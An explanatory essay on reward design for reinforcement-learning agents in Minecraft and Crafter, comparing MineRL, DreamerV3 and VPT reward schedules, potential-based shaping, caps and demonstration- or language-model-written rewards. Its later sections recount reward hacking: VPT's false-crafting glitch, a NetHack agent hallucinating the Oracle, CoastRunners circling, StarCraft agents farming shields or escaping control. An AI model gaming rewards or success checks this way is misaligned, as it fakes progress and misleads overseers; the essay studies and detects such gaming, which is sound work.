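*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how potential-based shaping can reverse an agent's choice between two states that end the episode. The first earns no reward but has a potential of 1,000, while the second earns 100 points and has a potential of 10. The agent's current state has a potential of zero, so with shaping the first ending is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.999, that is 999 against about 110, so the agent chooses the ending with no real reward. It makes the same choice whenever γ is above about 0.1.

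Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, including when time runs out, so that the last step subtracts any potential the agent has built up. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

Suppose MineRL's designers had done this, with no discount and a potential equal to the value of the items obtained before the diamond. An agent that made everything up to the iron pickaxe would earn 547 points and lose them all at the end. If it also found a diamond, it would still lose the 547 points but keep 1,024 for the diamond. The ranking of policies would then depend only on how often they found diamonds.

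### One-time payments set a new goal

The one-time payments in MineRL and DreamerV3 resemble potential-based shaping, but nobody takes the points back. Let Φ(s) now be the total value of all the items the agent has obtained so far in the episode, including the diamond and anything it has since used up. When the agent obtains a new item, it earns the increase in this total:

item reward = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = F + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

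The F part would leave the best policy unchanged if the potential went to zero at the end of the episode. But item rewards also include (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, and their potential is not reset to zero when the episode ends.

Without a discount, the additional term is zero, and the whole difference comes from the end of the episode. The agent's return is simply the total value of the items it obtained. Averaged over many episodes, this is

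value of a policy = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + v₁₂p₁₂

where v is the reward for each item and p is the share of episodes in which the agent obtains it. The agent's goal is therefore to maximise the expected value of the items it reaches. The diamond is only the last of the twelve terms.

With a discount, the additional term matters much more than the end of the episode. Suppose an agent obtains a one-point log 1,000 steps into a 12,000-step episode, with a discount factor of 0.999. The log is worth 0.37 points at the start of the episode. If the designers took back the point at the end, its value would fall by only 0.000006, because the end is so far away. Nearly all of the 0.37 comes from (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which gives the agent 0.001 points for every step after it obtains the log. To cancel the reward, the designers would also have to subtract 0.001 points at each of those steps.

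The Minecraft projects didn't use potential-based shaping. One drawback of this method is that the extra rewards cancel out over an episode. If the diamond is the only real reward, every episode without one has the same total return, whether the agent made an iron pickaxe or never touched a tree. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites a result by Wiewiora that this kind of shaping is equivalent to a well-chosen starting point for learning. An agent might start out believing that iron pickaxes are valuable, but if it never found a diamond, it would gradually learn otherwise. Item rewards give it a lasting reason to make them.

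*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately makes the same trade-off. Its method does not set the potential to zero at the end of an episode, so it learns faster but no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

Potential-based shaping can still help with a sequence of milestones. Ng and colleagues tested it in a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was minus the estimated number of steps remaining, so it rose with each flag. This shortened learning substantially, but the agent could also learn the task without shaping, unlike an agent that starts from scratch in Minecraft.

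A possible compromise is to start with ordinary extra rewards and shrink them to zero during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes one such method, PIES, which guarantees that the original best policy is also the best by the end. This might be risky in Minecraft, because an agent that finds a diamond in only one episode out of 250, as DreamerV3 did, would have very little reward left to maintain its earlier skills.

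### Knowing which rewards are left

The potential in these formulas depends on everything the agent has obtained since the episode began, which its current inventory doesn't show. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on the history of states the agent has visited, so the theory still covers this case. But the agent also needs to know which items can still earn a reward, or it can't estimate the value of its actions correctly.

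Suppose a MineRL agent has planks but no sticks. Making sticks earns 4 points if it hasn't made any in this episode and nothing if it has. If the agent can't tell which is true, and each is equally common, its best estimate of the reward is 2 points. This is too low before the agent has collected the reward and too high afterward, when it may lead the agent to make sticks it doesn't need.

The flag-collecting task has the same problem, and Ng and colleagues solved it by including the flags already collected in the state. In Minecraft, Hafner and colleagues do this with the maximum inventory counts described earlier, which make the potential easy to work out:

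Φ(s) = total value of the milestone items with a maximum count of at least 1

In DreamerV3, this is simply the number of milestones reached so far.

If a schedule rewarded several units of an item, the agent would need a running total for each item, because the maximum count it had held wouldn't be enough. For example, an agent that gathers a log, makes planks from it, and gathers another has obtained two logs but never held more than one.

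VPT has neither kind of record. Its only input is the screen, so it has to infer which rewards it has earned from its inventory and its memory of recent frames. The tech tree helps, since an agent with an iron pickaxe has almost certainly made a stone one. Death removes the clues from the inventory, because the agent starts again with nothing. The screen then looks much as it did at the start of the episode, but the agent may already have reached the cap on rewards for logs. Baker and colleagues leave the agent's memory intact when it dies, so the memory can still hold information about the death. It is unclear whether it also holds information about which rewards the agent has used up.

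### More iron pickaxes or more diamonds

Different reward schedules can favour different policies. Suppose policy A makes an iron pickaxe in 90% of episodes and finds a diamond in 10%, while policy B makes an iron pickaxe in 60% and finds a diamond in 20%. Both always obtain every item before the iron pickaxe (up to the caps, in VPT's case) and never find more than one diamond. Rewards are not discounted, and the table leaves out DreamerV3's small health reward.

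| Schedule | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 10 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 11.0 | 10 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 10.8 | A |
| VPT | 20 + 3.6 + 0.27 = 23.9 | 20 + 2.4 + 0.53 = 22.9 | A |
| MineRL | 291 + 230.4 + 102.4 = 623.8 | 291 + 153.6 + 204.8 = 649.4 | B |
| One point for a diamond, nothing else | 0.1 | 0.2 | B |

An agent that switches from policy A to policy B gets 30 fewer iron pickaxes and 10 more diamonds per 100 episodes. B is therefore better only if a diamond is worth more than three iron pickaxes. A diamond is worth four iron pickaxes in MineRL, one in DreamerV3 and two thirds of one in VPT.

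MineRL's steeply rising rewards therefore match the real goal slightly more closely here. If policy B made an iron pickaxe in 45% of episodes instead of 60%, it would average 611.0 points, and A would score higher under MineRL's schedule too.

VPT's result also depends on what happens after the first diamond, because its diamond rewards have no cap. B is the better policy if successful episodes average more than 12 points from diamonds and diamond pickaxes. Three diamonds and a diamond pickaxe in each episode would be enough, at 16 points. But if the successful episodes resembled those of the trained VPT agent, with perhaps three diamonds each and a diamond pickaxe in one out of eight, they would average only about 9 points, and A would still be better.

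Once it has an iron pickaxe, A finds a diamond one time in nine and B one time in three. An agent that made its pickaxe like A and then searched like B would find diamonds in 30% of episodes, which beats both policies under all four schedules. The agent has to choose between the two policies only if B's success depends on something it does before making the pickaxe. For example, B might carry its materials deep underground and craft the pickaxe there. It would then start its search close to the diamonds but be more likely to die before crafting the pickaxe.

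This limits the harm that one-time rewards can do. In MineRL, an agent that has collected the first eleven items can earn more reward only by getting a diamond. The cautious agent described earlier, which makes an iron pickaxe and then stays near the surface, scores well but isn't following the best policy, because it would lose no reward by looking for a diamond.

DreamerV3's health reward is a small exception. At 0.01 points per heart, an agent that dies scores 0.1 points less than one that finishes at full health. Without a discount, a search that has a 5% chance of finding a diamond but always ends in death has an expected value of 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 points, so the agent does better by staying safe. At DreamerV3's final success rate of 0.4%, an extra 4% chance of death would cancel the search's expected value. In terms of the theory, the health reward is a change in potential that is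 not reversed when the episode ends. Setting the potential to zero at that point and applying the discount in F would still penalize damage immediately, without discouraging the search.

### Farming and caps

Rewarding every unit of an item creates a bigger problem, because the agent can keep earning the reward instead of progressing. This is called farming. Suppose an agent can gather a log every 100 steps, each log earns 1 point, and there is no cap. With a discount factor of 0.999, an endless supply of logs is worth

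0.999^100 + 0.999^200 + 0.999^300 + … ≈ 9.5 points

As calculated earlier, MineRL's 1,024-point diamond is worth only about 0.05 points to an agent 10,000 steps away. The agent therefore does about 200 times better by gathering logs, even though one diamond earns more points than a thousand logs. It would choose the diamond only if it could reach it within about 4,700 steps, or just under four minutes.

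The discount causes this result. Without it, 10,000 steps of gathering would earn 100 points, and the diamond would easily be the better choice. The agent would still do best to spend any spare time on logs. If it had 18,000 steps and needed 10,000 of them for the diamond, it would gather logs for the first 8,000.

If only the first eight logs are rewarded, the agent collects them in 800 steps, or 40 seconds. Their rewards are worth 5.2 points when discounted to the start of the episode. This is still far more than the diamond is worth, so the agent gathers the logs first. After that, more logs earn nothing, so it has no reason to keep gathering them indefinitely instead of pursuing the diamond. If only the first log is rewarded, the detour lasts 100 steps, and the agent needs that log anyway.

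A cap on log rewards doesn't make the distant diamond reward easier to learn from. The diamond's discounted value is still 0.05 points when the search begins, so the agent may struggle to learn that the search is worthwhile.

Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to farm, with no need to cap the reward. If the potential were the number of logs gathered, each new log would earn almost a full point. The agent would then lose 0.001 points per step for every log it had gathered, and lose the remaining potential when the episode ended. The discounted total of these gains and losses would be zero, however many logs the agent gathered.

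### When the two goals agree

The case for rewarding each item once is that an agent has to collect the earlier items anyway to get a diamond. Suppose that each item is a strict prerequisite for the diamond and that rewards are not discounted. Every episode with a diamond then earns the maximum, which is 12 points in DreamerV3 (leaving out health) and 1,571 in MineRL. If the agent has enough time to find a diamond in every episode, a policy that always does so earns the maximum, and any policy that sometimes misses the diamond earns less on average. The best policy for item rewards is therefore also the best for finding diamonds.

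If even the best policy sometimes fails, the two goals can start to separate. Let T be the maximum return and d the reward for the diamond. A policy that finds a diamond in all but a share ε of episodes averages at least (1 − ε)T. The policy with the highest item reward must average at least as much, and each episode in which it misses the diamond costs it at least d. Its failure rate therefore can't be higher than

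ε × T ÷ d

The ratio of total reward to diamond reward, T ÷ d, is about 1.5 for MineRL and 12 for DreamerV3. If the policy best at finding diamonds fails in 5% of episodes, the policy that earns the most reward fails in at most 7.7% under MineRL's rewards and at most 60% under DreamerV3's. These are worst cases, and DreamerV3's is higher because the diamond is a smaller share of its total reward.

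The guarantee disappears altogether if the best possible diamond rate is below about 35% in MineRL or 92% in DreamerV3. VPT's agent and the winner of MineRL's 2021 intro track each found diamonds in about a fifth of episodes. The tech tree alone therefore can't rule out a conflict between the goals in Minecraft, though these results don't prove there is one, since a perfect player might do much better.

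In practice, the two goals probably agree over much of the path. VPT's agent and the human contractors each found a diamond in about a quarter of the episodes in which they made an iron pickaxe. As long as that fraction stays the same, making an iron pickaxe in more episodes produces more diamonds. The goals conflict when an agent can make more pickaxes only by reducing its chance of finding a diamond afterwards, as in the comparison of policies A and B. This can happen when the quickest way to the diamonds is also the most likely to kill the agent before it has a pickaxe.

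A shortage of time can have a similar effect, especially when the schedule rewards items the agent doesn't need. Suppose a VPT agent makes its iron pickaxe with one minute left and hasn't yet collected any coal or torches. If it can collect all the rewarded coal and torches in that minute, it earns 4 points. If it searches for a diamond instead and has a 5% chance of finding one, it earns 0.13 points on average. Collecting the coal and torches therefore earns 30 times as much as searching, even though only searching can yield a diamond.

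Scarce materials create another conflict, since torches use up sticks. An agent underground with coal, its last two sticks and no wood to make more can either make eight torches now for 1 point or save the sticks for an iron pickaxe worth 4 points. With VPT's discount factor, the pickaxe's reward is worth less than 1 point if it is more than about 1,400 steps (70 seconds) away. If the agent still has to find and smelt its iron, the torches may be the better choice, though making them rules out the pickaxe and therefore the diamond.

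Even items on the direct path aren't always required. Baker and colleagues report that their imitation-trained agent took items from village chests. If an agent found three iron ingots in a chest, it could make an iron pickaxe without a furnace or iron ore. VPT's schedule would still offer it 5 points for getting those two items, almost twice the reward for a diamond.

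## Collecting item rewards without progressing

An agent can collect item rewards without getting any closer to a diamond. It may be able to earn the same reward repeatedly, or earn one for an item it never made. The quickest way to earn a reward may make the next item harder to get, or the reward may be for an item the agent never uses. Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, VPT's caps stop an agent from earning endless rewards for crafting tables, but they don't stop it from earning the first reward without making a table.

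### Repeated rewards

MineRL's Dense task gives agents a clear incentive to collect the same items repeatedly, since 64 cobblestones earn as many points as a diamond. An agent might do even better by repeatedly placing a furnace and mining it again. If the software counts the recovered furnace as newly obtained, each round earns 32 points, and 32 rounds match a diamond without using up any materials. Treechop doesn't have this problem because gathering logs is the whole task.

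An agent with an incentive to farm rewards may not discover how. The repeated rewards on the 2020 MineRL leaderboard came from a software error, and participants reported the scores but not what the agents were doing. Other games provide clearer examples of farming.

Players of the boat-racing game CoastRunners try to finish ahead of the other boats, but they also get points for hitting targets along the course. Dharna and colleagues recount how an agent trained on the game's score found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

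The circling depended on the course as well as the scoring. The targets reappeared, and three of them were within easy reach in the lagoon. Dharna and colleagues think the agent probably wouldn't have learned to circle on a different course. A Minecraft agent underground with a pickaxe is in a similar position to the boat, because it has cobblestone on every side.

The 2021 NetHack Challenge is closer to the diamond task. NetHack players have to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. This is so hard that an agent rewarded only for succeeding would have nothing to learn from, so agents usually train on the game's score, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Many of the challenge's high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of descending. The danger of descending may have been part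 of the reason, since an agent that can't survive on the deeper levels loses points by going there.

Agents have also collected rewards without progressing in StarCraft II, a strategy game. Researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units or their shields, but one type of unit can regenerate its shields. The agents learned to let the shields recover and attack again instead of killing the enemy.

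Reward caps and one-time rewards prevent this kind of loop in Minecraft, and the same idea would work in the other games. A StarCraft agent could earn a reward only when an enemy's combined health and shields reached a new low, much as DreamerV3's agent earns a reward only for the first unit of an item. A NetHack agent could earn points for its first visit to each level but none for repeatedly killing monsters on level one.

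VPT set no cap on rewards for diamonds and diamond pickaxes, although an agent would gain the most by collecting these items repeatedly. If dropping a diamond and picking it up again earned another 8/3 points, an agent that did this once a second for the last minute of an episode would earn an extra 160 points. The trained agent's average return was only about 25, so it can't have been doing this often. But a designer should check that an agent can't earn a reward twice for the same object before leaving that reward uncapped.

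### Items that were never crafted

VPT's agent can craft an item by clicking on it in Minecraft's recipe book, which fills the crafting grid with ingredients. According to Dharna and colleagues, closing the inventory after the click but before the grid fills can make the item appear in the inventory. The game doesn't record a crafting event, the agent spends no materials, and it can't use the item. VPT's reward function still counted the item as obtained.

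The agent learned to exploit this, most importantly with crafting tables. It earned the point for a table but had no real table on which to make a wooden pickaxe. Capping the reward at one table doesn't help, because even the first reward is for a table the agent doesn't have.

The VPT researchers suspected that false crafting was the main reason the run from the foundation model failed. False crafting didn't occur in training from the early-game model, which had extra imitation training on the opening minutes of human play. They think this model had a stronger habit of making tables and tools properly. Once an agent regularly makes real tools, switching to false tables would lower its reward. Logs, planks, sticks and a false table earn at most 4 points, while an agent with a real table can earn up to 24 before its first diamond.

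This explanation is plausible, but Dharna and colleagues say the run failed to learn even what it needed for a pickaxe. Their claim conflicts with the 2022 results, in which the run reached furnaces and iron ore with an average return of about 13.

As a rough check using the reward schedule, suppose that every log, plank, stick, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe, furnace and torch in the run was false. At the caps, these are worth 9 points in total. The other 4 points must have come from cobblestone, coal and iron ore, which the agent can't get from the recipe book. Cobblestone and coal are worth at most 3 points together, so iron ore must have earned at least 1 point per episode on average. Iron ore is worth at most 4 points per episode, so the agent must have mined some in at least a quarter of episodes, which requires a real stone pickaxe.

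False crafting therefore can't have completely blocked Baker and colleagues' published run. It may have blocked an earlier run, or affected only some episodes of the published one. Jeff Clune is an author of both papers, so the later account comes from people close to the project, but it appeared four years later. The 2022 results are better evidence of how far the run got, and the 2026 account is good evidence that the glitch existed, but neither shows how much the glitch slowed learning.

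A better-established case comes from NetHack, where researchers wanted an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. Their agent succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier ones. But they found that it stayed on the first level, hunted a monster called a yellow mold and ate it. Eating the mold made the agent hallucinate, so other monsters seemed to change shape at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success.

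Earlier algorithms hadn't found this trick, and the researchers suspected that their agent did because it explored better. A detection error can therefore go unnoticed for years and matter only once agents improve.

In both cases, the software rewarded the appearance of an item or character instead of the event that was supposed to produce it. It is better to reward events that the game records. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this in a Minecraft task that ends with an iron pickaxe. Its reward schedule has twelve events, each with a cap.

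| Event | Points each time | Cap | Most it can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine a log | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Craft planks | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Craft a crafting table | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Open the crafting table | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Craft sticks | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Mine cobblestone | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Craft a stone pickaxe | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Craft a furnace | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Mine iron ore | 4 | 3 | 12 |
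| Smelt an iron ingot | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Craft an iron pickaxe | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | | | 140 |

If n(t) is the number of times an event has happened by decision t, r is its points and c is its cap, then the reward for that event at decision t is

r × [min(n(t), c) − min(n(t − 1), c)]

The agent's third cobblestone earns 4 × (3 − 2) = 4 points, and its fourth earns 4 × (3 − 3) = 0.

The agent would get no reward here for a false crafting table, because the game records no crafting event for it. The reward for opening a table is a second check, since the agent can open only a table that it can place.

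Rewarding events still requires caps, because an agent could put down a cobblestone and mine it again, and the game would presumably record another mining event. A cap of three limits the reward from this trick to 12 points. But the agent needs eleven cobblestones to make a stone pickaxe and furnace, so it has to gather the other eight without a direct reward.

Xu and colleagues used this schedule to train three language-model agents that bid for turns at controlling one player. In 32 worlds not used in training, the three agents together averaged 41.5 points, compared with 20.3 for a single agent. Everything up to cobblestone is worth 40 points. The experiments compare ways of coordinating agents, so they don't show how much the milestone rewards helped.

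### When the quickest reward gets in the way

A reward is deceptive if the quickest way to earn it makes the next one harder to get. Baker and colleagues give the example from VPT of an agent that has just made a wooden pickaxe. It can get cobblestone fastest by digging straight down, but this leaves its crafting table on the surface, and it needs a table to make a stone pickaxe. It would do better to pick up the table first, which takes a few seconds.

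The best policy under VPT's rewards would almost certainly take the table, but an agent that is still learning may not benefit from it yet. Suppose picking up the table takes 60 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, this delay reduces the value of the cobblestone by about 6%, or 0.06 points if the agent collects all eleven. If the agent makes a stone pickaxe 400 steps later, the pickaxe is worth 0.67 points. Considering only these two rewards, taking the table is worthwhile if it gives the agent at least a 9% chance of making the pickaxe.

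An agent that has never made a stone pickaxe may have a much lower chance than that. It then learns to leave the table behind, so it rarely has both the table and the cobblestone it needs to practise making the pickaxe. Caps and accurate detection don't help, because the cobblestone is real and the agent needs it.

Human play can help because players usually plan for the next tool, so a policy that imitates them may pick up the table before it has earned a reward for doing so. VPT's final agent learned to return to crafting tables it had placed, and it burned its wooden pickaxes as fuel when it moved on to iron tools. This suggests that it had overcome the problem, though it doesn't show whether imitation or later practice was responsible.

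Researchers can also change what the agent practises as it improves. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues trained a Minecraft agent to obtain whichever of 107 items they asked for. Several of these researchers later worked on VPT.

Choosing items at random wastes most of an agent's practice. If the agent is ready to learn only one of the 107 items, fewer than 1% of its attempts will be at that item. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted a rule for choosing what to practise next, called a curriculum, that would automatically find the items an agent was ready to learn.

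The obvious rule of practising items with a middling success rate can select items whose rate can't improve. For example, if the agent starts in a jungle in 20% of episodes, it can't obtain jungle planks in more than 20% of them, however skilled it is.

Their rule instead looks for items whose success rate is changing. For each item, it keeps a running average of recent results, p_fast, and smooths that average a second time to get p_slow, which responds later. The basic measure is

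learning progress = |p_fast − p_slow|

If the averages cover too short a period, the rule responds to random ups and downs, and if they cover too long a period, it misses recent changes. The next table shows some invented examples. The last column gives the results for a simpler version of the rule that counts only improvements.

| Item | p_fast | p_slow | Learning progress | Improvements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
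| Stone pickaxe, improving | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 20 points |
| Jungle planks, at their limit | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Furnace, getting worse | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 0 |
| Diamond, never obtained | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Kanitscheider and colleagues count declines as well as improvements, so an agent that is forgetting how to make furnaces gets more practice making them. When they counted only improvements, the agent repeatedly forgot and relearned many items. They also give extra weight to items with low success rates, because they wanted the agent to learn many items rather than perfect a few.

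The rule has no learning progress to detect for an item the agent has never obtained, such as the diamond. Kanitscheider and colleagues therefore add a bonus for obtaining new items during an episode, even items the agent wasn't asked for. The bonus for each item disappears once the agent can obtain that item reliably.

This could weaken a deceptive reward. Once the agent reliably obtains cobblestone, it earns no bonus for rushing to collect more, but it can still earn one for a stone pickaxe. The agent would then have less reason to leave its crafting table behind.

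Kanitscheider and colleagues counted an item as learned if the agent obtained it in more than 5% of attempts. With random practice and no bonus, the agent learned 17 items. A fixed bonus raised the number, and a bonus that disappeared for familiar items raised it further. With that bonus and the full curriculum, the agent learned 82.

The difference is large, but each version had only one training run, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. Kanitscheider and colleagues say results varied little between runs, but also describe the project as partial work that lacks comparisons with other methods. The number of items learned also doesn't measure how often the agent kept its crafting table, so the result is only indirect evidence that the method overcomes deceptive rewards.

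### Items the agent collects but doesn't use

VPT's reward schedule gives 2 points for coal and 2 for torches, which together equal the reward for an iron pickaxe. Yet the trained agent rarely placed its torches or burned coal in its furnace.

The agent seems to have collected most of these rewards. Without coal and torches, the items before the diamond are worth at most 20 points. The agent made an iron pickaxe in roughly 80% of episodes, so these items could contribute at most about 19.2 points to its average return of 25. Diamond pickaxes add another 0.2, which leaves 5.6 points for diamonds. The agent found diamonds in only about a fifth of episodes, so it would have needed more than ten diamonds in each of those episodes. The agent was much more likely making torches and leaving them in its inventory.

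The agent really has the items it is rewarded for, and it collects each reward only once. The designers wanted light in the caves, but they rewarded the agent for having torches. Making them probably takes a few seconds per episode and uses some coal and sticks, though Baker and colleagues didn't measure this.

An agent rewarded for placing torches instead could put all sixteen in one spot or, without a cap on the reward, keep picking them up and placing them again. If the aim is to find diamonds, it is simpler to remove torches from the list of rewarded items and see whether the agent does any worse. An agent that benefits from light could still learn to make torches because they help it earn later rewards, although that would take more exploration.

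The agent rarely collected spare logs, even though it could earn rewards for up to eight. Three extra logs are worth 3/8 of a point, but gathering them takes about 200 steps, which reduces the discounted value of all later rewards by 18%. An agent that expects to earn more than about 2 discounted points from the rest of the episode therefore does better to skip them. A small reward that comes before larger ones may not affect the agent's behavior.

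### Rewards based on human demonstrations

Designers can avoid choosing items by hand if they have recordings of successful play. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) uses such recordings to divide a reward that the agent would otherwise receive only at the end.

The idea comes from an earlier method called RUDDER. If an agent must find a key and unlock a door to receive treasure at the end of an episode, completing each step makes the treasure more likely. RUDDER trains a neural network to predict the final reward and gives the agent part of that reward whenever the prediction rises. The network needs many examples, whereas Align-RUDDER is designed to work with a few.

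Align-RUDDER borrows a technique that biologists use to compare proteins. It has five steps:

1. Group similar changes in the game into events, such as gaining a log, and turn each recording into a sequence of events.
2. Set a score for matching each event. An event that makes up a share p of the recordings scores 1/p, so rare events count for more.
3. Line up the sequences so that matching events fall in the same positions.
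4. Build a profile that shows which events usually occur at each position.
5. Compare the agent's play with the profile after every step, and reward the agent for any increase in its score.

If logs make up 20% of events and iron pickaxes make up 1%, a matching log scores 5 in step two and a matching iron pickaxe scores 100. Later, rarer items therefore earn larger rewards, which are calculated from the recordings rather than set by hand.

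The method also includes a correction at the end of the episode:

correction = original return − sum of the rewards already given

Suppose finding a diamond is worth 1 point. An agent that matches most of the profile but finds no diamond might earn 0.8 points along the way. The correction is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, so the agent's total is zero, the same as if it had done nothing. Patil and colleagues don't discount rewards, so every episode keeps its original return and the best policy stays the same. MineRL's item rewards would give an agent up to 547 points without a diamond.

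Farming should also be difficult, because the profile has a limited number of places for each event. If successful players gather three logs, the profile has no place for a fourth, so it can't raise the score the way the first three do. The correction would eventually cancel any extra reward, but an agent might still learn a bad habit before the correction had much effect.

The main risk is that the profile rewards the agent for resembling the recordings. Patil and colleagues assume that the recordings they align follow the same strategy. If some players build their furnace on the surface and others build it underground, combining their recordings could blur the order of events. The technique works best with only about 20 types of event, because with too many, a good match becomes hard to tell from a random one. Someone must also record successful play first, so the method can't guide an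 agent to a diamond if no demonstrator has reached one.

In a small test with a key and a chest, Patil and colleagues trained both reward models on two, five or ten episodes. Align-RUDDER detected 96% of the important events on average, compared with 46% for RUDDER's neural network. Align-RUDDER's agent also mined a diamond in Minecraft, but Baker and colleagues put its success rate, and that of a similar agent, at about 0.1% in 15 minutes with simplified controls. So the method can produce useful rewards from a few recordings, but a good reward isn't enough to make an agent reliable.

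### Rewards written by a language model

A language model can write rewards without recordings. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 in three roles. A designer writes the reward as a program, a critic checks it for mistakes, and an analyser studies the trained agent's failures and suggests changes. The designer then revises the program, and training starts again from the original agent.

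The reward at each step has two parts:

R = sparse + dense

The sparse part of the reward is 1, 0 or −1, and is for events such as success or death. The dense part is 0.1, 0 or −0.1, and guides the agent between those events. The language model determines when each part is positive or negative, but can't change the amounts.

Li and colleagues describe three rounds of changes to a reward for finding diamond ore underground. The first version rewarded movement, so the agent learned to go back and forth without getting anywhere. The designer then rewarded it for reaching places it hadn't visited.

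The agent was also dying in lava, so the designer added a penalty when lava stayed in view. The agent responded by looking up or down until it couldn't see the lava, which also stopped it from exploring properly. The designer then restricted how far the agent could tilt its view, and the agent learned to turn left or right and keep searching.

The back-and-forth movement is a clear example of reward farming in Minecraft, although the agent was collecting exploration rewards instead of items. Limiting the size of the dense reward didn't prevent it. Without a discount, ten steps at 0.1 points each earn as much as finding the ore, and the agent had up to 60,000 steps. The fix works like a one-time reward, because a place is new only once. A reward machine would also avoid this loop by moving to the next stage after each reward.

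The critic evidently missed these problems, since only programs that passed its review went into training. It could check whether the code matched the designer's intentions, but the agent moved back and forth only after it had learned to exploit the reward.

The analyser has a different weakness, because it looks for the causes of failure in episodes marked as failed. It may never examine an episode that the software wrongly records as a success, as happened with NetHack's imaginary Oracle. The agent in that case also learned from a reward based on a language model's judgement of progress. Automatic revision therefore still needs an accurate test of success and someone to watch the apparent successes.

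Li and colleagues report that their agent obtained a diamond in 36.5% of attempts. VPT's rate was almost 20%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because Li and colleagues used MineDojo, a different research version of Minecraft. Their result still suggests that a language model can write useful rewards, especially if it can revise them after seeing what the agent does.

### Telling farming from failed exploration

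An agent that farms rewards and one that can't find the next item both stop making progress, but they need different fixes. More exploration may help the stuck agent find the item, but it may only lead the farming agent to a loop that earns more reward.

The average return doesn't always show whether an agent is progressing or only collecting rewards. In early StarCraft II experiments, agents learned to run outside the area where the software let them control their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well enough to earn the rewards. Researchers saw the rewards rising and thought the agents were learning to fight.

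Curves for individual items are more informative. They should show the share of episodes in which the agent obtains an item and the average number of units it collects. The table lists the patterns to look for.

| Problem | Average return | Item curves |
|---|---|---|
| Failed exploration | Stays flat | The agent keeps obtaining the same items and never reaches the next one |
| Farming | Keeps rising | The agent collects more units of one item, but later items don't become more common |
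| False detection | Rises, then often stalls | The agent earns rewards for more items than the game says it made |
| Deceptive reward | Rises, then often stalls | The agent obtains one item more often but rarely goes on to the next |

These patterns depend on the reward schedule. If rewards are capped, a farming agent's return eventually stops rising, so farming can look like failed exploration. Repetition can't raise the return when each item is rewarded only once, unless the software has a bug.

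One-time payments also allow an exact check. Without discounting, the average return should equal the sum of each item's reward multiplied by the share of episodes in which the agent obtains it. Suppose a MineRL agent obtains a log in 90% of episodes, planks in 80% and sticks in 50%, and nothing else. Its average should be

0.9 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 points

If the software reports 9, it is probably giving each reward twice.

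Researchers can check for false detection by comparing the rewards with the game's own records. Crafting a table uses up four planks and adds one to the count of tables crafted, so a crafting reward given without either change is false. VPT's environment already reported game statistics and inventory contents, so this comparison could have revealed false crafting without anyone watching the agent play.

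The comparison matters for VPT's run without a KL penalty, in which the agent learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, but an agent that made false tables could show the same four items and the same return. False crafting is less likely here because the run started from the early-game model, which Dharna and colleagues say didn't have the problem. A record of real crafting events would show which explanation is correct.

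Researchers can also change the task and see how the agent responds. If they double the episode length, an agent with an uncapped loop should earn roughly twice as much from it, while a stuck agent should gain little. If they stop rewarding the suspected item and continue training, a farming agent should gradually abandon the loop. The earlier test for forgetting would also help. If an agent makes a wooden pickaxe once it has a real crafting table and the materials, an earlier step was probably holding it back.

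## Crafter's achievement score as a proxy

Item curves show where an agent is stuck, but they make it hard to rank agents, since different agents may do better on different items. Crafter therefore combines its success rates into a single score. Agents don't train on this score, so training doesn't teach them to farm it. It is still a proxy, because researchers use it to decide which methods are better.

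### The game and its reward

Each Crafter episode takes place in a new world, a grid of 64 by 64 cells containing grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. At each step, the agent sees a small picture of the nine-by-seven area around it, with its inventory underneath, and chooses one of 17 actions. It loses health if it goes without food, water or sleep, or if a monster attacks it. An episode ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 steps.

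Crafter's tech tree is simpler than Minecraft's. It has no planks or sticks, and making a tool takes one action. Its longest chain has eight achievements: collect wood, place a table, make a wooden pickaxe, collect stone, make a stone pickaxe, collect iron, make an iron pickaxe and collect a diamond. The iron pickaxe also requires coal and a furnace. The other achievements include drinking water, defeating a zombie, waking up after sleeping, and eating a plant grown from a sapling.

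The agent earns 1 point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, much like DreamerV3's reward for Minecraft items. It also loses 0.1 points for each health point it loses and gains 0.1 for each one it recovers. An agent that loses three health points to a zombie and later recovers them therefore loses 0.3 points and gains 0.3, so its return is unchanged. Over a whole episode, the health rewards add up to

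0.1 × (final health − starting health)

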